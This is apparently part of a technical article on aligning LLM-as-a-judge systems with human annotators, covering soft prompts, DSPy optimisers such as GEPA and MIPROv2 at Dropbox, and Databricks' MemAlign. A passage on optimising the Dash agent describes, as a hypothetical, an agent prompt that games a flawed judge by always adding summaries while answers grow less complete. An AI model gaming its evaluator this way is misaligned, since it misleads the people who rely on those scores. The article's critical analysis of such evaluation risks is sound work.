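### The experiment

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tested soft prompts on judges in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*. They used data from *FairBotBench* (2025), a set of dialogues between customers and a shopping chatbot. Its makers generated neutral dialogues, turned them into more problematic variants and had people rate the replies. The English version is a translation, so some nuances of tone may differ from the original.

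Three annotators scored each chatbot reply from 1 to 5 on bias, toxicity and personalization, and the rounded mean served as the correct answer. The training set had 9,615 replies and the test set 1,941. Janusko and colleagues used four frozen backbones (Qwen 3.5 0.8B and 9B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B) and trained a separate soft prompt of 32 vectors for each pairing of backbone and dimension. The text prompt contained a short standard rubric. For comparison, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, scored the same test replies using the same rubric, without additional training.

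Agreement with the human scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose after training in all 12 combinations of backbone and dimension. For Qwen 3.5 0.8B, alpha rose from −0.762 to 0.746 on bias and from −0.754 to 0.735 on toxicity. Mean absolute error across the combinations ranged from 0.89 to 2.64 points before training and from 0.35 to 0.82 after it.

The trained Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people more closely than both OpenAI models did on all three dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B clearly beat both OpenAI models on personalization and roughly matched GPT-5.6 Terra on bias and toxicity. The smallest Qwen model also beat both on personalization, but Llama 3.2 1B did worse than both on all three dimensions.

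In most of the trained conditions, more than 94% of scores also fell within one point of the human score. This measure is fairly easy to do well on, because human scores on bias centre on 3 and those on toxicity are mostly 4 or 5. A program that always answered 3 on bias would probably do well too, although its alpha would be around 0 at best.

### Why the untrained judges did so badly

An alpha far below 0 means the judge's scores differ systematically from the human ones. If people gave every reply a 5 and the judge gave every reply a 1, the observed disagreement would be about twice what chance predicts from the pooled scores, and alpha would be close to −1. The two untrained Qwen judges came close to this pattern, giving mostly 1s and 2s for bias and toxicity, whatever the reply.

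Llama 3.1 8B had partly reversed the toxicity scale. Its alpha was −0.539, but when Janusko and colleagues flipped its scores, so that 1 became 5 and 2 became 4, alpha rose to 0.391. The model evidently distinguished polite replies from rude ones to some extent but scored them in the wrong direction. The prompt is easy to misread because the term "toxicity score" suggests that a high number means a toxic reply, while the definitions give a 5 to polite and respectful replies. The Qwen judges may have given low toxicity scores for the same reason, since most of the replies were harmless.

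Much of the largest gains therefore came from correcting how the judges used the scale. A function fitted afterwards could have reversed Llama's scores without any training, but it could not have distinguished between replies that a judge had given the same score.

A control experiment supports this reading. Janusko and colleagues placed 32 random, untrained vectors before the rubric, using ten random seeds. Some of these vectors improved the worst judges, presumably by disrupting their tendency to give the same low scores. The results varied widely from seed to seed, especially for Qwen 3.5 9B on toxicity. Trained vectors did better in nearly every case, so training clearly helped, but the judges that random vectors could improve were weak baselines.

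### The annotators' guideline

Changing only the prompt produced the result that most complicates the case for training. Janusko and colleagues replaced the standard rubric with the guideline that the human annotators had followed. Without any training, this raised alpha on toxicity from −0.398 to 0.757 for Qwen 3.5 9B and from −0.539 to 0.644 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The trained Llama judge averaged 0.752 on toxicity over three training runs, so the guideline alone achieved about nine tenths of the improvement. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 0.757 out of 1 with the guideline, so training could add at most 0.243. Janusko and colleagues report that their trained judges still did better than the judges with the guideline. But anyone deciding whether to train a judge should compare it with the best available prompt, and the benefit on toxicity is then much smaller than in the headline figures.

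The guideline is longer than the standard rubric, but its descriptions of the five toxicity levels are shorter. It adds mostly general instructions, including that scores run "from 1 (worst) to 5 (best)". It also includes the question of whether the language is polite, professional and respectful, which implies that a high score is good. These few words may account for most of the improvement. The study doesn't test this by adding them to the standard rubric, which would be easy to do.

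On bias and personalization, the guideline helped only some models. The bias scale has the same confusing direction as the toxicity scale, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but a reversed scale matters less when most human scores are near 3.

Other studies found that more detailed instructions don't reliably help. *CQA-Eval* (2025) gave GPT-4o coarse and fine-grained versions of the annotation instructions for long answers to clinical questions. The fine-grained version improved agreement with experts on correctness when the scale had three points, but the coarse version worked better for relevance. Fine-grained yes-or-no ratings lowered agreement.

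Clearer wording also can't replace information from the raters. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most, without using human labels. On a dataset of summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change (a difference of −0.007 in rank correlation, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. The FairBotBench guideline differs from such a rewrite because it is the text the annotators worked from.

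The guideline also weakens the comparison with the OpenAI models, which received only the standard rubric and might have improved with the guideline too. Janusko and colleagues did not train any vectors with the guideline in the prompt, so the experiment does not show how much training adds to a good prompt.

### Stability and transfer

The larger Qwen model gave stable results, with a standard deviation in alpha of at most 0.015 across three training runs with different random seeds. Llama 3.2 1B was much less stable. Its standard deviation was 0.09 on personalization in one configuration, and its results on bias were erratic when its vectors started from random values. A team using a small backbone should therefore train several times before trusting a result.

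Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people slightly better, by 0.03 to 0.08, when it had only the trained vectors and no written rubric. Part of this gain may come from a change in how the score was read, because in this test Janusko and colleagues took the most probable of the five digits instead of letting the model write freely. But for Llama 3.1 8B, removing the rubric lowered alpha on toxicity from 0.752 to 0.583.

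To see whether the toxicity adapters worked on other data, Janusko and colleagues applied them to 940 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements for testing hate-speech detectors. Three of the four untrained judges had an alpha below 0, and all four improved with the adapters. Qwen 3.5 9B did best with an alpha of 0.619, followed by Llama 3.1 8B with 0.410.

Janusko and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors learned more than how often each score occurs in FairBotBench, which seems right. But the ToxiGen test used the standard rubric again, with 5 as the score for harmless text. An adapter that had learned only which end of the scale means harmless would also have improved the results. A run with the guideline would have helped separate the two explanations.

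### Limits of the comparison

For each backbone and dimension, the main results use whichever starting values, random or copied from text, did better on the test set. This makes the trained judges look slightly better than they would on new data. The effect is probably small for Qwen 3.5 9B, whose results barely varied, and larger for Llama 3.2 1B. A team can avoid this by making such choices on separate data and using the test set only once.

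The study also doesn't compare its method with LoRA. Hu and colleagues found that prefix tuning, a related method, was hard to optimise and didn't improve steadily as they added parameters. LoRA might therefore have done better on the same labels, though it would have produced a larger file, which would still be tiny compared with a language model.

Finally, the judges' scores are compared with the average of three raters, not with a held-out rater, so an alpha of 0.75 could be close to the human level or well below it.

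### Storing, swapping and refreshing adapters

Suppose a company runs judges for 100 clients, each with its own standards on three dimensions. With Llama 3.1 8B, 300 soft prompts would take up about 79 MB and 300 of the smaller LoRA adapters about 2 GB, compared with 4.8 TB for 300 retrained models. Storage is a good reason to use either kind of adapter instead of retrained models, but 2 GB is so little that storage is hardly a reason to choose soft prompts over LoRA.

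Soft prompts are somewhat easier to swap than LoRA adapters. Requests for different clients can run in the same batch because each request includes its own vectors, and the 32 extra tokens add little delay. Merging a LoRA adapter into the model's weights eliminates its delay, but the merged model then serves only one client. Current server software can serve many clients by keeping unmerged adapters in memory and applying them side by side, as Thinking Machines describes.

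Adapters of either kind, like fine-tuned weights, can't simply be moved to a new backbone. A vector trained for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so it doesn't fit Llama 3.2 1B, which uses 2,048. Where the sizes match, the same numbers would probably have a different effect in the new model, though Janusko and colleagues didn't test such a transfer.

The labels are the main expense. With three annotators per reply, the training set required 28,845 ratings for each dimension, or about 160 hours of work at 20 seconds per rating. The study doesn't show how well an adapter would do with a tenth of the data, so a team can't assume that a small adapter needs few labels. If the company's standards change, the team has to relabel the data and retrain the adapter, as it would with a fine-tuned judge, whereas a written guideline needs only an edit and a fresh check against the held-out set.

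People can also read a guideline, but they can't inspect a soft prompt to find out why a judge has become stricter. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* recommends trying an ordinary prompt first, then a soft prompt, and LoRA or a similar adapter only if those fall short. The FairBotBench results support starting with the prompt, in particular with the instructions that the human raters received.

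## Automatic prompt optimisation: Dropbox's search relevance judge

If a judge given the raters' guideline still disagrees with people too often, an engineer can compare its verdicts with human labels and rewrite the prompt to correct its mistakes. A prompt optimiser automates this work by generating new versions of the prompt, testing them on labelled items and keeping those that improve the judge's agreement with the human labels. The judge's weights don't change, so the method also works on closed models. Dropbox, the file-storage company, used optimisers to move its search relevance judge to a cheaper model. The main risk of both manual and automatic editing is overfitting, where a new prompt improves agreement on the labelled items but not on new ones.

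### Editing a prompt by hand

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, had language models turn short records of facts, some deliberately false, into sentences. A judge rated from 1 to 5 how faithful each sentence was to its record. To tune the judge, the researchers labelled 540 sentences. They agreed on guidelines, discussed every unclear case, added their decisions to the guidelines and rechecked all the scores. They then repeatedly edited the judge's prompt, using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, until its scores came closer to their labels. Once the prompt was final, they labelled another 108 sentences as a held-out set.

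Kochelka and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point error counts 16 times as much as a one-point error. DeepSeek scored 0.555 on the tuning items but only 0.350 on the held-out ones, which they attribute to overfitting. With the same prompt, Kimi K3 scored 0.712 on the tuning items and 0.711 on the held-out ones. The scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also dropped little, if at all. The prompt edits probably corrected mistakes that DeepSeek made on the tuning sentences. If the prompt had instead contained the answers to those items, the other models' scores would probably have dropped too.

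The choice of judge also affected the study's main result. DeepSeek scored sentences from false records 0.177 points lower than sentences from true ones, while Kimi scored them only 0.049 points lower. Without the held-out labels and the other judges, the researchers could have mistaken a flaw in DeepSeek's judging for a flaw in the models that wrote the sentences.

### MIPROv2 and SIMBA

DSPy is an open-source framework that includes several prompt optimisers. The developer defines the task, supplies labelled examples and writes a metric, a function that scores each output. For a search judge, the input is a query and a document, the output is a relevance score, and the metric measures how close that score is to the human one. An optimiser can change the prompt's instructions, its demonstrations (worked examples), or both.

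MIPROv2 searches for a good combination of instructions and demonstrations. According to DSPy's documentation, the optimiser first runs the judge on many training items and keeps the outputs that score well as possible demonstrations. A language model then drafts candidate instructions based on the task, the data and these outputs. Finally, MIPROv2 tests combinations on small batches of items. A statistical model uses each result to predict which combinations are worth trying next, so the optimiser doesn't have to test them all.

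SIMBA focuses on items the judge gets right only some of the time. By default, it takes a batch of 32 items and has the judge score each one six times, using various prompts from its pool. It ranks the items by the gap between their best and worst results. From the items with the largest gaps, it creates up to seven new prompts, either by adding a successful output as a demonstration or by having a language model write a new rule. It tests these prompts on the same batch, adds them to the pool and moves to the next batch. With the default settings in DSPy's published code, eight rounds require up to about 3,300 judgements, and a final comparison on the whole training set adds more.

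### GEPA

Both of these optimisers learn from the metric's score alone. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*, also uses written feedback, such as a rater's reason for a score. It works as follows:

1. GEPA divides the labelled items into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on every selection item.
2. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs the judge on a few feedback items, three by default.
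3. The metric returns a score and written feedback for each verdict.
4. A second model, usually a stronger one, reads the prompt, the verdicts and the feedback, and writes a revised prompt.
5. The judge scores the same few items again with the revised prompt. If the average improves, GEPA adds this prompt to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set.

The loop repeats until the budget runs out, and GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

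In a hypothetical round of optimisation, an employee searches for "parental leave", and the judge's prompt is just an instruction to score relevance from 1 to 5.

| Document | Human score and reason | Judge, old prompt | Judge, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave policy from 2021, marked as replaced | 2, the rules have changed | 5 | 3 |
| Meeting notes that mention parental leave once | 2, no details | 4 | 3 |
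| Current leave policy | 5, answers the question | 5 | 5 |

According to the feedback on the first document, the judge scored it three points too high and gave the matching title as its reason, but the rules have changed. From this and the feedback on the meeting notes, the second model writes a new rule that matching words are not enough and that a document that has been replaced scores 3 at most. The mean squared error on the three items falls from (9 + 4 + 0) / 3 = 4.3 to (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.7, so the revised prompt joins the pool.

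The new rule can also do harm, for instance when someone deliberately searches for the 2021 policy. Suppose the selection set has 40 items, and the revised prompt does better than the old one on 12, worse on 4 and equally well on 24. GEPA keeps both prompts in its Pareto set because each is the best so far on some items. It removes a prompt from this set only if another makes it redundant. GEPA then picks the next prompt to revise at random, with each prompt's chance proportional to the number of items on which it is best or tied for best. The revised prompt therefore has a 36 in 64 chance of being picked, and the old one 28 in 64.

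This variety seems to matter. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average gain of 12.4 points with Pareto selection, compared with 6.1 points when the optimiser always revised the best prompt. Across six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA improved scores by 12.2 points and MIPROv2 by 5.6. The tasks included math, question answering and following instructions, but none involved matching human ratings.

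GEPA's advantage also depends on good feedback. If the metric returns only a number, the second model receives no explanation of why a verdict scored badly. According to DSPy's *Optimizers* guide, MIPROv2 may then be the better choice for the same budget.

### Dropbox's relevance judge

Dropbox Dash searches a company's files and messages and answers questions about them. In *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance*, Meyerzon (2026) explains that an LLM judge labels pairs of queries and documents in advance to train a faster ranking model, because the judge would be too slow to rank results for users directly. A small group of people labels internal, non-sensitive data to tune the judge, which then produces hundreds of thousands of labels or more. Any systematic error in the judge can therefore carry over into the search results.

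Dropbox has people review the cases where the judge is most likely to be wrong, such as documents that it rated low but users clicked on. Some of the judge's errors come from missing knowledge. For example, "diet sprite" is the name of an internal performance management tool at Dropbox, but a judge could easily mistake it for a soft drink. Dropbox therefore lets the judge look up unfamiliar terms before scoring.

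Human raters score each document from 1 to 5 and add a short explanation. Dropbox compares the judge's scores with theirs using normalised mean squared error (NMSE), the average squared gap between the two scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100 (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026, *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*). The largest possible gap is four points, or 16 when squared, so an error of one point on every document would presumably give an NMSE of 100 × 1/16 = 6.25.

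### Moving the judge to a cheaper model

Dropbox's best judge ran on OpenAI's o3, which was too expensive for the number of labels the company wanted. It chose the open model gpt-oss-120b as a replacement, but the prompt written for o3 worked less well on that model. Dropbox then ran GEPA with feedback that combined the size and direction of each error, the rater's explanation and the judge's own reasoning.

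In the first attempts, GEPA copied keywords, usernames and whole phrases from the training documents into the prompt, which helped on those documents but not on others. It also sometimes changed the rating scale to 1–3 or 1–4. Dropbox then added a reminder to the feedback, prohibiting both and asking for general rules instead.

The best optimised prompt cut NMSE by 45%, from 8.83 to 4.86. On the five-point scale, the typical (root-mean-square) error fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9. Adapting the judge to a new model now takes one to two days instead of one to two weeks, and Dropbox can label 10 to 100 times as much data for the same money.

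The time saved is probably a more dependable result than the drop in error. The prompt that scored 8.83 had been written for o3, so the comparison doesn't show how GEPA would do against two weeks of manual work on gpt-oss-120b. Wang and Meyerzon don't give o3's own error, so it is unclear whether the cheaper judge is as good as the one it was meant to replace. They also don't say whether they measured the 4.86 error on items that GEPA had not used. If GEPA had used those items, the true error is probably somewhat higher.

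### A smaller model and its malformed outputs

Other programs read the judge's scores, so each output has to be valid JSON, a structured text format. Dropbox tested whether gemma-3-12b, a much smaller model, could meet this requirement, and counted every unreadable output as completely wrong. This time it optimised the prompt with MIPROv2.

| Prompt for gemma-3-12b | Readable outputs | Malformed outputs | NMSE |
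|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 498 | 358 | 46.88 |
| After MIPROv2 | 847 | 9 | 17.26 |

Optimisation clearly improved the judge's formatting, but it may not have improved agreement with people, although Wang and Meyerzon present it as improving both. If each malformed output counted as an error of 100, the 358 malformed outputs (41.8% of the 856) contributed 41.8 to the original NMSE. The other 498 outputs would then have had an average NMSE of only 8.7. By the same calculation, the 847 readable outputs after optimisation had an average NMSE of 16.4, nearly twice as high.

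This doesn't prove that the judge got worse. The documents it could handle at first may have been easier, and the calculation would show an improvement if the penalty per failure were below about 89. But a combined figure like this can improve while agreement declines, so a team should report malformed outputs and errors separately. Dropbox eventually decided that gemma-3-12b was too weak for its most important judging.

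### Restricted edits to the production judge

Dropbox was more careful with the o3 judge, because several systems already relied on it and a full rewrite could have changed its scores in unexpected ways. When the judge's score differed greatly from a rater's, people wrote down what the judge had misunderstood, and the team condensed each explanation into a one-line instruction. One instruction was to lower the score of any document more than a year old by at least a point, unless it was clearly still valid. DSPy could only choose which of these instructions to add to the prompt and how to combine them.

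This makes it easier to trace a new error to the instruction that caused it. It also limits overfitting, because the optimiser can't copy phrases from the training data. The optimiser can still pick instructions that happen to suit the labelled items, however. Wang and Meyerzon report that the small changes together produced a substantial improvement.

### Optimising an agent against its judge

*How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes how Dropbox later used aligned judges to improve the Dash chat agent, which searches for information and answers users' questions. People first scored a small set of internal chats on five dimensions, including whether the agent had understood the request and chosen the right sources. They added notes and codes for common failures, and Dropbox used these labels to optimise the judges' prompts. GEPA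 then rewrote the agent's prompt. It replayed past chats with each new version and used the judges' scores and reasons to guide the next revision.

After launch, incomplete answers fell by 26%, answers that missed a key aspect of the request fell by 13%, and the agent used 5.4% fewer tokens.

In the second stage, GEPA searches for the agent prompt whose answers the judges score highest, even if some of those scores are mistaken. Suppose a judge marks every answer that ends with a summary as complete. The current agent rarely writes summaries and gives complete answers 80% of the time. A new prompt produces complete answers only 75% of the time but always adds a summary at the end, so the judge passes every answer and GEPA selects the new prompt. The earlier check against human labels would have revealed little of this problem, because few of the old agent's answers contained summaries.

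Jumani and Meyerzon don't say whether people or the judges counted the incomplete answers after launch. If the judges did, the 26% could partly reflect the judges' errors. The agent's responses became 9.8% shorter on average, so it didn't get higher scores by writing longer answers. Dropbox also limited most edits to small changes, checked each prompt automatically and tested whether the gains were statistically significant. These precautions help guard against broken prompts and lucky results, but not against a judge's consistent errors. To find those, people would need to label a fresh sample of the new agent's answers.

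*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that optimising prompts against strict judges led to narrow prompts that tended to overfit, while lenient judges led to more general ones. Prompts optimised with a lenient judge also did better under a strict judge than prompts optimised with a strict judge did under a lenient one. Testing an agent with a second judge can therefore reveal some overfitting, but not errors that both judges share.

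### Results from other judges

The bank J.P. Morgan built INSTAJUDGE, a library that needs about 20 to 50 labelled items, for use with closed models. Jang and Silavong (2025), in *INSTAJUDGE*, tested it with GPT-4o on four internal datasets, including customer chats and answers based on retrieved documents. Their own method chooses demonstrations from human-labelled items by drawing ten sets of eight, each with roughly the same mix of scores as the full data, and keeping the set on which the judge makes the most mistakes. These demonstrations show the judge how strict the raters are and where it goes wrong.

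Combined with optimised instructions, this method improved agreement by 64% on average. About half of that average comes from two of the 22 relative gains (480% and 253%), which started from correlations below 0.1. The median gain was about 37%. In absolute terms, agreement rose by about 0.13 on measures with a maximum of 1, which is still a useful improvement. Optimising only the instructions gave an average gain of 27%. By contrast, Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's instructions alone beat MIPROv2's instructions and demonstrations together. Demonstrations may be more useful for judges because a rater's strictness is hard to describe in words.

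The method didn't help when GPT-4o rated the quality of retrieved documents, where inputs averaged 6,100 tokens. This matters for search judges, which often read long documents.

An engineer can also search over more than the prompt. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) compared 4,480 judges for about $2,000. They combined seven open models with 80 prompts, four levels of randomness (temperature), and a choice between showing the judge the two answers in one order or in both orders. To save money, they tested every judge on 400 comparisons, the best 1,200 judges on 1,200 comparisons, and the best 400 judges on 3,548.

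The format of the verdict mattered almost as much as the model. Scoring both answers from 0 to 10 worked best, and asking for an explanation reduced agreement, though this may not apply to newer models that reason before they answer. The search mainly found a cheaper judge. On 3,000 new comparisons, the best large judge agreed with people 49% of the time, while an existing judge based on GPT-4o mini reached 50% but cost 2.5 times as much. Always choosing the longer answer reached 42%.

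No optimiser has proved best for every judge. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 configurations of GEPA, SIMBA and other optimisers on the FairBotBench data, with GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4 as judges. It looked for configurations that no other beat on both error and token use. Only two qualified for both judges, and both used a simple method in which a stronger model writes twelve new rubrics and the optimiser keeps the best. With three runs per configuration, the exact ranking is uncertain, but using more tokens didn't guarantee a better judge. On Gemma 4, the largest SIMBA configuration used 26.3 million tokens and did no better than a medium one that used 18.7 million.

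### Overfitting to small label sets

An optimiser can overfit even if it never copies a phrase from the data. Suppose it tries 20 prompts that all agree with experts on 80% of items overall. On a test of 25 items, the best of the 20 will score about 93% on average through luck alone, if their errors are independent. With 400 items, the best would score about 84%. The more prompts an optimiser tries and the fewer labels it has, the more the best prompt's score overstates its true agreement with experts.

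A held-out set solves this problem, but the default settings don't create one. SIMBA chooses its final prompt on the training data. GEPA does the same unless the developer supplies a separate selection set, according to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*. That set can't also serve as the final test, because GEPA uses it to choose the prompt. DSPy recommends at least 200 examples for longer MIPROv2 runs to prevent overfitting.

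The held-out set also has to be large enough. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) describes tuning a judge for a research assistant at the drug company AstraZeneca. Five experts scored 30 of the assistant's answers on four dimensions. DSPy's simplest optimiser, LabeledFewShot, picked demonstrations at random from 20 of these answers, and agreement on the ten held-out answers rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

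The ten answers yield 40 scores, and a score one step away from the experts' majority verdict counts as half right. The improvement therefore amounts to five scores moving one step closer to that verdict, which is too few to show that the judge would score other answers better. Some test questions may also have been rewordings of training questions, in which case the judge had already seen examples much like the ones it had to score. The researchers drew all 30 questions from a pool of 20 basic questions and their rewordings, so at least ten repeated a basic question already in the sample.

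A prompt can also fit the recent data too closely. Kleinkop and colleagues let optimisers update a judge's prompt as new labels arrived, then abruptly changed the mix of good and bad replies. In one set of runs with GPT-5.4 nano, the medium version of the rubric-writing method had 58% less error than the original prompt just before the change and 12% more just after it. After further updates, it ended with 25% less error than the original prompt. A held-out set drawn from the old mix of replies would not have revealed this weakness.

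### Why a prompt may not suit another model

Some of the changes an optimiser makes to a prompt correct one model's tendencies. An instruction to be stricter helps a lenient judge but makes a strict one too harsh. Models also differ in how much instruction they can follow. In Salinas and colleagues' experiment, one group of prompts suited small models and another suited large ones, and demonstrations helped large models but confused small ones.

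Some prompts do work well on other models. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, where they raised the average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About half of the 9-point gain came from one question-answering task, for which GEPA had written detailed advice on finding missing information. Such advice can help any model because it explains the task. Judges may benefit less from reused prompts, because much of their disagreement with people comes from how a particular model uses the rating scale. A team that changes its judge's underlying model should test the old prompt on the held-out set and optimise again if agreement has dropped.

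### What prompt optimisation requires

The method needs far fewer labels than fine-tuning. Labelling 200 items at two minutes each takes about seven hours, plus time for the held-out set and the written reasons that GEPA uses.

The optimisation itself is cheap. By DSPy's estimate, a typical simple run costs about $2 and takes about ten minutes, though large models or datasets can raise the cost to tens of dollars. For an example with 100 items and two prompts to optimise, DSPy's estimate is that GEPA needs 1,330 to 2,045 scored outputs, depending on the budget setting. At half a cent each, those judgements would cost about $7 to $10, and the stronger model that writes the revisions may cost more. MemAlign, the Databricks tool, is designed to be faster and cheaper still.

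A longer prompt makes every judgement slower and more expensive, especially if it contains many demonstrations. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's.

The team needs an engineer who can write the metric and the feedback function, but it doesn't need anyone who can train a model. Experts can read and edit the finished prompt, as they can a written guideline. But if the criteria change, they also have to review the old labels before the next optimisation run.

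## Storing expert feedback in a memory: Databricks' MemAlign

A prompt optimiser turns a set of labels into one fixed prompt, so each new correction requires another run or a manual edit. MemAlign, the Databricks tool, instead stores corrections in a memory outside the model, and the judge looks them up when it scores a new item. Experts can therefore add or remove one comment at a time. MemAlign processes a few dozen comments in under a minute, and in Databricks' own tests it judged new items about as well as prompt optimisers did.

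### Earlier practice: corrections as examples

The simplest memory is a list of past corrections. *Aligning LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Preferences* (Chase, 2024) describes one in LangSmith, a product for testing and monitoring AI applications. When a user changes a judge's score, LangSmith stores the item with the corrected score and any explanation the user adds. It then inserts stored corrections into the judge's prompt as worked examples.

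LangSmith puts five examples in the judge's prompt by default and picks them at random if more are stored, according to its developer LangChain. With 50 stored corrections, each has a 10% chance of being included, however relevant it is. MemAlign instead retrieves the examples most similar to the case being judged, and it also turns comments into general rules that the judge sees every time.

### One comment, from storage to deletion

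Suppose a user asks a database assistant for revenue by customer segment. The assistant writes a query that reads the company's raw order table, and the judge passes it. An expert fails it and comments: use certified views, not raw tables. (A certified view is a version of the data that the company has checked and approved.)

A language model reads the expert's comment and writes a general guideline, which Databricks words as "Always prefer certified views over raw tables". The guideline goes into semantic memory, the store of general rules. The query, with the expert's verdict and comment, goes into episodic memory, which holds specific cases, particularly difficult ones that the judge got wrong. A separate embedding model converts each stored case into a vector, and similar texts have vectors close together.

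A week later, another user asks for monthly revenue by region, and the assistant again reads the raw table. The judge now receives its original instructions, all the guidelines, and the five stored cases whose vectors are closest to that of the new case. It can fail the query under the guideline, and the earlier case shows how the expert applied it.

A year later, the company replaces its certified views with a new reporting system. The team marks the old case as outdated and runs unalign, a function in MLflow, the open-source platform that includes MemAlign. This removes what MemAlign derived from the case. According to MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*, the guidelines appear at the end of the judge's instructions, so the team can check that the old rule is gone. This check is useful because other comments may have produced a similar rule.

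### The benchmark against prompt optimisers

Databricks compared MemAlign with MIPROv2, SIMBA and GEPA on five types of judgement: correctness, faithfulness to a source, safety, preference between two answers, and scores from 1 to 5 on ten narrow criteria such as the use of humour. The judges learned from up to 50 examples per dataset and were tested on the rest. All judges ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and each experiment was run three times. MemAlign retrieved five cases per judgement.

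An alignment run with MemAlign cost $0.03 and took about 40 seconds on average, compared with $1 to $5 and 9 to 85 minutes for the optimisers. These averages cover only the ten narrow criteria. MemAlign also handled up to 1,000 examples in about a minute and a half. The time saved matters more than the money because an expert can correct a verdict and see the effect almost at once, though a team that aligns its judge once a month would hardly notice either saving.

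On examples from the training set, MemAlign often scored above 90%, while the optimisers tended to level off in the 70s and 80s. MemAlign's score is less impressive because the judge can retrieve the expert's verdict on the same item it is scoring, but it does show that corrected mistakes tend to stay corrected.

On new examples, MemAlign beat the optimisers on correctness and roughly tied with them on the other four types. Databricks measured numerical scores with the concordance correlation coefficient, which also penalises a difference in scale. If a judge gives 2, 3, 4 and 5 where people give 1, 2, 3 and 4, concordance is only 0.71. MemAlign's scores began to improve after 2 to 10 examples. On preferences between two answers, it started lower than the optimisers but caught up after 5 to 10 examples.

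The comparison may favour MemAlign somewhat. Databricks developed MemAlign and ran the tests. It gave GEPA the "light" budget, and 50 examples is well below the 200 that DSPy recommends for longer MIPROv2 runs. It didn't test fine-tuning.

The results on the ten narrow criteria also provide little evidence of how well MemAlign learns from human experts, because GPT-4 wrote both the scores and the comments in the data. Those data come from the Feedback Collection, the training set of the early judge Prometheus. The safety data are more relevant because medical experts at the health-app company Flo Health labelled them.

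### Comments or labels?

Databricks argues that one comment can state a rule that would otherwise take dozens of labelled examples to convey. But in its own test, comments worked only slightly better than labels alone when there were five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed as examples were added. The test used only one of the narrow criteria, whether an answer interprets technical terms correctly.

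Comments probably help more with local rules than with technical terms, because a model already knows much more about technical terms than about a company's certified views. In Databricks' original example, the expert had three objections to the database query, and the use of raw tables was only one of them. The judge couldn't identify any of them from a bare "fail", and would need other queries with only one of these faults to work out which ones matter.

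On the same criterion, removing either memory lowered agreement. The choice of model mattered less after alignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. GPT-4.1-mini started low but matched GPT-5.2 after 50 examples.

### The Genie Code judges

Genie Code is a Databricks assistant that writes notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) for data analysis and machine learning. In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues describe nine judges that each score one aspect of a notebook from 1 (bad) to 3 (good), or mark it as not applicable. Experts scored 50 notebooks with the same rubrics and gave a short reason for each score. The untrained judges were too generous, and their mean absolute error exceeded 0.4 points on four of the nine aspects.

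To measure the improvement, the team divided the 50 notebooks into four groups, aligned each judge on three groups and tested it on the fourth, then repeated this until every group had been used for testing. Aligning one judge took about 25 seconds per round.

| Aspect of the notebook | Error before | Error with MemAlign | Reduction | Reduction in points | Reduction with guidelines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
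| Model training | 0.680 | 0.180 | 74% | 0.500 | 0.420 |
| Model use | 0.562 | 0.125 | 78% | 0.438 | 0.294 |
| Data imputation (filling in missing values) | 0.474 | 0.053 | 89% | 0.421 | 0 |

These three aspects were the worst at the start and the only ones that improved by a statistically significant amount. On data exploration, the fourth problem case, the error rose from 0.407 to about 0.54, though this could be chance. The experts disagreed most on this aspect, so their comments probably gave the judge inconsistent guidance.

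The largest reduction in error, 89%, may be based on few notebooks. Errors of 0.474 and 0.053 would result from nine one-point mistakes and one such mistake on 19 notebooks, or from 18 and two on 38. The 89% would then represent 8 or 16 corrected scores. Part of the gain may also come from stricter scoring, which a score mapping could have provided. The team didn't compare MemAlign with a score mapping or a prompt optimiser.

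The last column of the table shows the results for judges that received only the guidelines, without the stored cases. They did worse on almost every aspect, although Nosov and colleagues had expected the cases to be of little use, since 50 varied notebooks might contain nothing similar to a new one. On experiment logging, where the original judge had been nearly perfect, the error rose from 0.062 to 0.396. A team should therefore test each judge separately and keep the original wherever it already agrees with the experts.

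### A test outside Databricks

Cui, Fang and colleagues at Tongji University built a similar memory for judges that decide whether chatbot answers comply with Chinese content rules (*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, 2026). For each wrong verdict, a DeepSeek model used the question, the answer, the verdict and a legal expert's comment to write a general rule and a corrected example.

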